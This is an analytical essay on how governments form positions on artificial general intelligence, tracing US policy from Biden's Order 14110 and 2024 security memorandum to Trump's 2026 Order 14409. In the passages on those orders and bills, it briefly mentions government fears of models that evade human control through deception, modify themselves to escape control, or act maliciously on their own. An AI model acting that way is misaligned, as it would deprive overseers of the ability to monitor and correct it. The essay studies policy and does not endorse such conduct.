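# How governments formulate positions on artificial general intelligence

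## What a government position on AGI is, and how to find one that was never written down

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Several companies intend to build it, and some of their leaders say it already exists. Governments have written much less about it. *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, May 2025) examined official AI documents from the European Union and eleven countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and reported that none of the documents addressed AGI.

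A government can act on a view of AGI that it has never published. It may pay for computing capacity that makes sense only if much stronger AI is coming, or block chip exports because officials fear that a rival will develop AGI first. A government's declared position is what it says about AGI in laws, orders, strategies, speeches and official answers. Its revealed position is what its spending, rules, contracts and appointments imply. The term is adapted from economics, where a buyer's choices reveal preferences that the buyer may never state. The two positions can differ, and either can change when new people take office.

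### Definitions of AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, collects the main ones. A 1997 paper on international security by Mark Gubrud defined AGI as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most paid work. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI and placed ChatGPT and Gemini on the lowest, "Emerging". Others use a financial threshold, such as $100 billion in profits.

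*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. It sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and divides cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10 points. A system scores 100 only if it reaches the adult level in all ten. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5, in 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but its zero for storing long-term memories would have limited it to 90 even with full marks in everything else. These models are now old, but the scoring method still explains much of the disagreement, because a system could do a large share of the world's paid work and fail this test only because it can't store long-term memories.

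OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 provided a public example of the dispute. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had objected to earlier claims of this kind in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that definitions based on benchmarks or economic output weaken an older idea of AGI, which required flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. ARC-AGI-3 tests roughly that ability by requiring a system to work out the goals of unfamiliar environments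 without instructions. Astra's score depended on the software around it: 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning between requests.

"Superintelligence" causes a different confusion. In the research literature it means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, but some US legislators set a much lower threshold. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, applies the term "artificial superintelligence" to a system that matches people across most tasks, works autonomously for long stretches and could modify itself in ways that might escape human control. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, applies it to any system that matches people across a broad range of tasks. They announced the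 proposal on the day of Astra's release, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office. If Brockman is right about what OpenAI has built, their ban would arguably cover it. Official vocabulary adds to the confusion because the US executive branch has called all AI "Super Intelligence" since 29 September 2026, and the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI".

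Whether a government has a position on AGI depends on how AGI is defined. A search of US law for the term itself finds a position from December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence act, requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee on advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", but does not define the term. Five months earlier, Senator Mike Rounds had defined it in a similar bill, the US Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, a scheme to retrain office workers whose jobs AI has taken would also be evidence of a position. Under DeepMind's levels, so would every law on general-purpose chatbots, because those chatbots count as "Emerging" AGI. The European Union would then have had a detailed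 AGI policy since it adopted its AI Act in 2024, although Koundouri and colleagues counted the EU's documents among those that do not address AGI.

The plain definition of AGI in terms of most cognitive tasks works best for comparing governments. It is close to the wording legislators have used, and it is narrow enough that not every AI policy counts as an AGI policy.

### Five questions that a position answers

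A complete position on AGI would answer five questions.

1. Does the government expect AGI, and when? A ministry that expects it within three years has reason to act now on power stations, security clearances and unemployment insurance. A ministry that expects it in thirty can leave all of this to its successors.
2. Does it want AGI? Officials may expect a technology and dread it, or want it and doubt that it will come.
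3. Who should build it? Candidates include private companies in general, one domestic company that the state supports (a national champion), a state laboratory, an international project, and nobody.
4. Is it a race against a rival? If officials believe so, delay has a cost that they would otherwise not count, and a limit on domestic companies looks like help for the other side.
5. What limits apply? A government may require tests before release, set a compute threshold (an amount of computation used in training, above which a rule applies to a model), ban some systems outright, or rely on promises from companies.

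Most governments answer only some of these questions, and different parts of one government may answer them differently. Sanders and Casar answer nearly all of them. They do not want superintelligence, they think nobody should build it, and they think the United States should seek agreements to stop it everywhere. But they are two members of Congress, and their position is not that of the United States. Section 1535 is law, but it covers fewer of the questions. In it, Congress asked the committee to assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and to plan for people to be able to override advanced AI, but did not say whether the country should want AGI or who should build it.

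### What each kind of evidence can prove

The table lists the evidence by how firmly it commits a government, from most to least. A statute ranks above a minister's remark because legislators must vote for it and it binds people, while a minister can withdraw a remark the same day.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes and executive orders | What officials must do, and by what date | That the people who passed or signed them expect AGI, or that anyone carries them out |
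| Budgets | How much a government will give up for an aim | Which belief justified the sum, when one item serves several aims |
| Rules and contracts | Who bears a duty, who gets paid, and which events the parties planned for | The views of officials outside the agency concerned |
| New offices and appointments | Which problems leaders want people to work on, and whose expertise they trust | That the office has influence, or that an appointee's old opinions will become policy |
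| Official answers to parliaments, courts and inquiries | The line that the government is willing to put on record | What officials think in private, because such answers often commit to as little as possible |
| Speeches and interviews | What a leader wants an audience to hear | That the government will act on it |
| Recollections after leaving office | Motives and quarrels that no document records | What happened, unless documents of the time agree |

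This order suits the question of what a government is prepared to do. A speech may be a better source for what it expects, because statutes seldom contain forecasts, though readers can easily mistake a deadline for one. Under Section 1535, the committee must report by 31 January 2027, and its legal basis expires at the end of that year. The expiry date is weak evidence that Congress expected the matter to be settled by then, because temporary committees commonly have one. Bills need similar care. Hawley and Blumenthal want the Department of Energy to prepare options for superintelligence that include "potential nationalization". Their bill is evidence of what two senators were willing to propose in September 2025, but not of the administration's policy.

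Second-hand accounts rank below everything in the table. The Next Web, in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), reported Brockman as saying that Astra qualifies as AGI, a firmer claim than the one in Axios. According to the same article, he also told reporters that the US government had reviewed the model and requested no changes. The review was voluntary, and its framework expressly disclaims any power to clear a model before release, so the lack of an objection was not an official finding about Astra or about AGI.

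### An invented example

Suppose that the technology minister of Carravia, an imaginary country, tells parliament that AGI is speculation and that the government has no policy on it. In the same year, the government budgets 4 billion crowns for a computing centre, although the ministry forecasts that public bodies need about 1.5 billion crowns' worth of computing. The government also pays the operator, a Carravian company, an extra 200 million for a clause that lets the state take over half the machines within 48 hours if "a system able to do most office work" appears anywhere in the world.

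The minister's answer is weak evidence, because a minister has good reasons to avoid headlines about AGI. So are the 2.5 billion crowns that the forecast does not explain, since a wish for jobs in a poor region would explain them just as well. The clause is better evidence, because if officials chose it freely, they must have given AGI some chance, and the price shows roughly how much. If they believed that being caught without the machines would cost the country 10 billion crowns, paying 200 million for the clause would be worthwhile at any probability above 2%. The contract therefore shows that officials thought AGI was possible and worth insuring against, but not necessarily likely, and the minister may have been sincere.

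If the operator wrote the clause and persuaded the ministry to pay for it, the 200 million crowns would be evidence of the company's skill in selling, and the belief behind the clause would have come from the company rather than the government.

### Whose interest is the national interest?

Governments usually justify such spending by the national interest, and political scientists have long disagreed about where that interest comes from. In *Defending the National Interest* (1978), Stephen Krasner studied US policy towards American companies that mined and drilled abroad. He treated the state, by which he meant chiefly the White House and the State Department, as an actor with aims of its own. He inferred the national interest from what these officials pursued. Their aims counted if they concerned society as a whole, did not simply serve one group, and kept the same order of priority over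 time. His best evidence came from disputes in which officials overruled the companies.

Other scholars explain policy by the influence of business. In the simplest version, companies lobby. They meet officials, give money, hire former officials and supply information, and policy shifts in their favor. Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has an advantage even when it doesn't lobby, because elected officials need growth and jobs but cannot order companies to invest. Officials therefore avoid measures that might frighten investors.

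Later work found that this power varies between companies. In a 2014 article, Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke compared the British and American bank rescues of 2008. They argued that HSBC could decline the British government's scheme because it earned most of its income outside Britain, while the large American banks had to accept Washington's terms because they depended on their home market. By this reasoning, an AI company that needs one country's chips, contracts and customers has less power over that country's government than you would expect from its size.

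Expectations about AGI make it harder to tell whether a policy serves the state or a company. An official who believes that the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting military lead has a national-security reason to help the domestic company closest to it, and that company has a commercial reason to encourage the belief. Krasner would look for an aim that the government keeps after a change of president and even when it hurts the company. Most policies in this field are only a few years old, so there is still little record to check.

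### What researchers have found about company influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the study closest to the subject. They asked whether AI companies were achieving regulatory capture in the United States, which they define as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and was produced by company influence. Kevin Wei held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. He spoke to one serving and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and ten people from civil society, four of them from the EU or the UK. The team did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI models. Wei showed the interviewees a table of ways in which companies influence policy, asked which mattered most, and invited additions.

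Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss at all, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, control of information about AI systems in 9, and the high status of technical experts and executives and influence through the media in 7 each. Only four interviewees named donations and gifts. Most worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none, and just three discussed companies using rules against competitors. Interviewees said companies made several arguments to policymakers about the national interest, including that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China.

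Most of the interviewees did not think that US policy was already captured. The counts show how many interviews raised a channel, not how well it works, and the ready-made table may have prompted some answers. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews predate Donald Trump's return to the presidency. A more serious problem is how to define capture. The interviewees gave 14 different goals when asked what AI regulation should achieve in the public interest. If experts disagree that widely, deciding whether an outcome harms the public interest is itself a political judgement.

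Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), sorted the content of 100 news articles into 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances. In 49 of the articles they also found arguments that justified the companies' side. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15) and appeals to the national interest. This is good evidence that national-interest arguments are common in disputes over AI rules, but weaker evidence of capture. A quarter of the articles came from the researchers' own discussion forum. Two people read each article, and before discussing their differences they chose identical mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. One of the mechanisms is the "conflation of public and private interest", so the readers had to decide for themselves a point that governments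 and their critics dispute. Birhane and colleagues make no claim about cause, but they say that governments depend deeply on the infrastructure of large technology companies, which extends Lindblom's argument beyond investment.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines one channel of influence, the written comments that US agencies invite on proposed rules. The team extracted the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters. Universities, public bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The paper concludes that public comments alone give little support to the idea that companies win by flooding regulators with technical information. An agency's mention of a comment also doesn't prove that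 the comment had influence. The paper cites a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

The interviews and the comments are fairly consistent. Only one of Wei's interviewees mentioned companies overloading officials with information. Most pointed to agenda-setting, much of which happens before an agency consults the public.

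### Tests of influence

Five checks help to tell whether a company shaped a government's position or merely agreed with it. Each can mislead if used alone.

Timing is the easiest to establish. If officials drafted a measure before the company asked for it, the request did not cause it. If the request came first, it still may not have caused the measure, because companies often ask for things they know are coming. The evidence of influence is much stronger when officials who had opposed a measure suddenly support it soon after the request.

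Matching text can show that two documents share a source. The Rounds bill and Section 1535 have nearly the same list of committee members, the same three deadlines, and the same unusual series of technologies, from "world models" to "neuromorphic computing". These matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. But a reader cannot tell from them who first wrote the shared passages, or why the definition of AGI disappeared between July and December. The same caution applies when a company's paper and a government's order share a phrase.

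Asking who gains from a policy narrows down who may have influenced it, but does little more. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who argues that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture. A policy that enriches a company may still serve the public, and officials may have chosen it because it does.

Disagreement between companies is more informative, because a government cannot follow all of them at once. One of Wei's interviewees warned against treating the industry as a single bloc. Another suggested that large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that competitors face the same costs. If companies disagree and policy follows the one with the best access, lobbying is the more likely explanation. Krasner's account becomes more plausible when policy goes against all of them and matches aims that officials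 have held for years.

The last check is whether officials had reasons of their own, such as intelligence assessments, government tests of models, pressure from voters, or views they published before taking office. These reasons may be only partly independent. An official may sincerely fear losing a race to AGI but have taken the forecast behind that fear from a company's chief executive, so it helps to trace the forecast back to whoever first made it.

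Most of these checks can miss the kind of power Lindblom described. If ministers drop a rule because they expect investors to leave, there is no request that a researcher could date and no text to compare. Any evidence is in the officials' own explanations, such as a minister mentioning a planned data centre when asked about a safety law, or a cabinet paper listing lost investment among the costs of acting.

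## From Biden to Trump: what changed in US policy and what survived

Joe Biden's administration never published a policy on AGI. The best evidence of its position comes from an executive order from October 2023, a national security memorandum from October 2024, and a small institute in the Department of Commerce that tested AI models. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. He left the memorandum in force for another sixteen months, and his officials renamed the institute but kept it running. In June 2026 he signed an executive order asking companies for early access to their strongest models, which Biden's officials had also wanted.

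### Order 14110 and its compute threshold

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October 2023. The order does not use the term AGI. Its main category was the "dual-use foundation model", a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten national security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. The last example was the closest the order came to the fears that researchers associate with AGI.

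Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents make demands on industry. Companies had to report to the government their plans to train such models, their measures to protect the finished models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to train or release anything.

Until the Department of Commerce could write a better definition, the duty covered companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³.

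Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, or 38% of the threshold. This estimate multiplies the model's 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the roughly 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) it was trained on, then by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Outside estimates for GPT-4, the best-known model when Biden signed the order, are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

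Estimating the cost leads to a similar conclusion. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large AI models at the time, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and companies might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 30,000 chips would need a little over three months to reach 10²⁶ operations. If each chip costs $2 an hour, the total would be about $140 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

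So the threshold exempted universities, start-ups and probably every model then on the market. It was set to cover the next generation of models, which only a few companies could afford to build. This is some evidence that officials were worried about future models, because a government worried only about the chatbots of 2023 would have chosen a lower threshold. But officials may also have simply wanted to spare most of the industry the paperwork.

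The threshold had a known weakness because it measured the computation used to train a model, not what the model could do. Better training methods let companies reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses more of the dangerous models each year. The threshold also had little time to work. Commerce proposed a rule requiring regular reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3 above 10²⁶ operations, but xAI released it in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order.

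### The 2024 memorandum and the AI Safety Institute

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, came closer to a forecast. In it, Biden told his agencies that the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating" and that AI might continue to become "more powerful and general-purpose". He also warned that competitors might soon spend sums that American developers could not match without government support. The memorandum does not use the term AGI either.

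Its list of tests is more revealing than its forecast. Biden directed the AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up in 2023, to seek voluntary pre-release tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. The institute was to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts autonomously, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. The last possibility is central to many forecasts of AGI. The institute also had to find ways of measuring general reasoning. The National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the Department of Energy had the same time to develop tests for nuclear risks.

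Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024, 88 days before the next inauguration. Almost all its deadlines were 90 days or longer, so most of the work fell to the winner of the 5 November election.

The institute had little power. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the results and left out the other frontier companies. Biden set no limit on how powerful a model could be. Judging by his actions, his position was that private companies should build very powerful AI, that the United States should stay ahead of its rivals, and that the government should learn what the models could do before the public used them.

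### What Biden's officials said about AGI

At a press briefing on 13 January 2025, a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, to name the greatest threat to national security. He said Russia or China would be an easy answer, but instead named the speed at which AI would transform the world, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that he called later that week to warn that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe, and whether China or the United States prevailed. He thought the government would need a new kind of relationship with AI companies because so much capability was in private hands, but he could not yet describe that relationship.

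According to the same article, Biden's senior officials publicly raised concerns that included misinformation and lost jobs, but told the reporters on background that they calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead. The claim is hard to check because the officials are anonymous and the wording is the reporters' summary. It is consistent with the administration's strongest measure, its restrictions on chip exports to China.

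After leaving office, Sullivan spoke directly about AGI. In the summer of 2025 he told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that officials had to plan for transformative AI within a couple of years as "a distinct possibility". He did not think it was certain to arrive by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because well-informed people disagreed so widely. He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build superintelligence, and had asked technologists how realistic it was. Some found it entirely credible and others less so.

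He divided the risks into four groups: security, economic, social and what he called existential, such as losing control of superintelligent machines. He took existential risks seriously but found them too hard to reason about, and preferred to work on concrete dangers such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Sullivan and Tal Feldman's later *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) bases a strategy on uncertainty and advises against betting on a single forecast. It identifies three open questions: whether progress leads to superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier at all.

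AGI may have entered White House planning as early as 2022. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* describes an exercise Sullivan organised that year on how an AI arms race with China might unfold, including "possibly even the arrival of AGI". The quoted words are the interviewer's, and the exercise's results remain secret.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, was more definite about timing in Ezra Klein's interview *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025). He doubted that a system able to do almost any cognitive task would arrive within about four years, but expected something like it in that time. He said the administration had been "building a foundation" for a technology that would arrive under its successors.

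Klein then asked why officials had done so little if they expected perhaps the most transformative technology in history within two or three years. Almost everything they asked of companies was voluntary. Buchanan replied that people can see a technology coming without knowing what to do about it in 2027 or 2028. He thought chip controls were worth having early under almost any forecast, and that the AI Safety Institute would help the next government decide what else to do.

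Buchanan and Sullivan had a reason to present themselves as far-sighted after they left office. But the tests that Biden ordered in October 2024 support their accounts, because an administration that had given no thought to AGI would hardly have asked whether models could automate the development of other models. They seem to have thought AGI was likely enough to justify some precautions, but their forecasts did not lead them to impose heavy costs on American companies.

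### The handover, January to July 2025

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's orders. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The decision therefore came before the new administration had reviewed any evidence about AGI.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which makes it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). Both presidents wanted the United States to lead the world in AI, but Biden had specified "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Trump dropped those adjectives and added a demand that AI systems be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

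In Order 14179, Trump told three advisers to review what agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that hindered the new policy. Because the order had these actions reviewed case by case instead of cancelling them all, a programme could survive if someone in the administration found it useful. Trump also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

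Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach to foreign leaders on 11 February, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's declaration.

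Vance also said in the speech that AI would make workers more productive and would not replace them, which is hard to reconcile with an AGI that can do most cognitive work. He argued that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Few of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had raised this kind of regulatory capture.

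The speech is a poor guide to what Vance privately expects from AI. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government might have to pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know and worried that China would continue if the United States stopped.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware judged in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that the centre's main work hardly changed. It still tested frontier models for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons.

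The wording of its mandate supports that judgement. Biden's memorandum made the institute the government's "primary" point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. In May 2026, CAISI said Lutnick had designated it as industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing. It also said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and still convened the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that the institute had set up in November 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed for the first time, giving the centre agreements with more companies than the institute had under Biden.

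The White House did care who ran it. According to Tom's Hardware, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to become director, but held the job for four days. The article cites a *Washington Post* report that White House officials were uneasy about his connection with Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

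### What the AI Action Plan says about AGI

The White House published the plan that Trump had ordered, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. Its three parts cover faster innovation, infrastructure such as power stations and data centres, and diplomacy and security. The plan does not contain the terms "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence".

Some of the Plan's measures nevertheless make more sense if much stronger AI is coming. The Plan calls for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and for research on how to understand and control AI systems, because developers often cannot explain why their models behave as they do. It also calls for the Department of Labor to plan for a range of possible effects on employment, and supports rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. The employment measures would be part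 of an AGI policy under the definition in OpenAI's charter, but they are also ordinary precautions for a government that expects AI to improve at a moderate pace.

Sullivan approved of much of the Plan. A week after publication he said that it reflected a bipartisan consensus on investment and on working with allies. He also praised its section on biological risks, which renewed a Biden proposal for screening orders of synthetic DNA. He was more concerned that the administration had decided to sell advanced chips to China, despite the Plan's language about keeping them out of the country.

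### David Sacks and other advisers

David Sacks, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist, was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until late March 2026. He was one of the three people Trump told to review Biden's measures, and he helped write the Action Plan. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes him as an "accelerationist" who believes that any federal regulation will harm American innovation and sees a potentially existential race with China for advanced AI.

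Sacks was sceptical that AGI was near. In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote on X that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI, in which one leading model would improve itself until it left all others behind, had been wrong. He pointed out that the leading models were performing at about the same level and that companies were specialising. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further that month, calling the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved.

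Both men based a broad conclusion on a few months of evidence. Similar scores show that no company has pulled ahead, but not how fast the companies are improving as a group. We also can't tell from the posts what either man believed a year later, when models were far stronger.

Sacks's scepticism is consistent with his talk of an existential race if the race is for customers. He wanted the rest of the world to run on American chips and models, and a country can win or lose that contest without anyone building AGI. Buchanan and Sullivan also wanted American technology to spread abroad, but they gave more weight to reaching the most powerful systems first. Officials in both administrations could therefore say the United States was in an AI race with China while disagreeing about what the winner would get.

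### Order 14409 and the model that prompted it

Anthropic's Mythos model changed the administration's priorities in the spring of 2026. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company limited its release, fearing that hackers would use it against critical infrastructure. In early May, Trump's officials were considering mandatory review of new models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, and the officials drafting the order settled on a voluntary scheme.

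Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an official who said that Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning without anyone's knowledge and "derailed it". Kahn reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who run companies that develop advanced models, made similar calls. Sacks reportedly argued that voluntary review would become a licensing system in practice, and that a later president could make the review compulsory. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China.

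By the tests of influence described earlier, there is strong evidence that the calls delayed the order. Officials had negotiated the text for weeks, Sacks had reportedly told them he would not oppose it, and the reversal came within hours of his call. But the main accounts rely on unnamed officials. The companies were also divided, since Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favored the scheme.

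Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a version of the order anyway. Axios still described Sacks as an adviser in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). On the opposite side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly wanted the order signed, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for compulsory tests. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release.

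Order 14409 appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns the defence of computer networks. Section 3 deals with advanced models and works as follows:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
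3. A developer may ask the government whether a model that it is building meets that standard.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them.

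Under a final clause, nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The draft that Trump had declined to sign already included this clause, so the clause had not been enough to satisfy Sacks.

The most visible change was a cut in the period of government access, from up to 90 days in the draft to 30 in the final order. The draft's period ended at release, but the final order's ends when trusted partners receive the model, and the order sets no minimum or maximum time between then and public release. The government could therefore have a model for longer than 30 days before the public does. The cut is in the direction Sacks wanted, but its practical effect depends on the detailed framework.

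The White House said on 3 August that it had finished that framework, but did not disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then the government had reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders cannot tell what ability makes a model "covered", or what officials do if a model worries them.

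### How much of Biden's approach came back

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasted the new order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The contrast is fair for the reporting duty, which was compulsory, but less fair for testing, which was voluntary under Biden too. The Congressional Research Service noted that some tasks in the new order resemble tasks in Order 14110.

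Trump's Order 14409 more closely resembles Biden's memorandum. In 2024 Biden told the NSA to create classified tests of how much AI models could help with cyberattacks, and in 2026 Trump told it to lead a classified benchmark of much the same thing. Biden's instruction was technically still in force, because Trump did not withdraw the memorandum until 5 June 2026, three days after signing the order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

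Trump changed who leads the testing of AI models and what they test for. Biden gave the lead to a civilian institute and asked it to cover biology, chemistry, autonomy and cyberattacks. Section 3 of Trump's order covers only cyber abilities and gives the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The institute's parent agency is only consulted, although the institute, now called CAISI, continues its own tests under its agreements with the companies. Trump also replaced Biden's compute threshold with a measure of ability. This fixes the threshold's main weakness, because the order could cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking and might exclude a huge model that is not.

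NSPM-11 keeps part of the older concern about control. It requires the AI that national security agencies use to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. These requirements cover the government's own systems, so they don't apply to a company that loses control of a model in its laboratory.

| Biden-era instrument | What happened | What remained in late 2026 |
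|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked, 20 January 2025 | Some similar tasks in Order 14409 |
| Reporting duty above 10²⁶ operations | Revoked with the order | No federal duty, though California uses the same number in a 2025 state law |
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed CAISI, June 2025 | Voluntary tests with more companies |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Kept and renegotiated | Similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
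| National Security Memorandum 25 | Kept until 5 June 2026, then replaced | NSPM-11, with more emphasis on rapid adoption |
| Classified NSA tests of cyber ability | Revived in Order 14409 | A secret benchmark that decides which models are "covered" |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Revived in the AI Action Plan | A shared aim of both administrations |
| Rules for civilian agencies' own use of AI | Revised, 2025 | Replacement guidance from the White House budget office |

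The table omits actions the administration took without a published rule. Kahn reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, and calls this a kind of ad hoc licensing. Tests by OpenAI and the British government found that the company's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but it did not receive the same scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Biden never used Order 14110 to block a model. On this evidence, Trump's actions in 2026 were more interventionist than either his own order or Biden's.

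### A change of belief or a change of allies

Different beliefs about AGI could explain why US policy changed in 2025. Among Biden's officials, Buchanan expected something close to AGI during Trump's term, and Sullivan planned for the possibility. Trump's officials Sacks and Krishnan thought recent evidence had refuted such forecasts. An official who doesn't expect AGI has less reason to prepare for models that evade control, and more reason to worry about the drawbacks of preparing.

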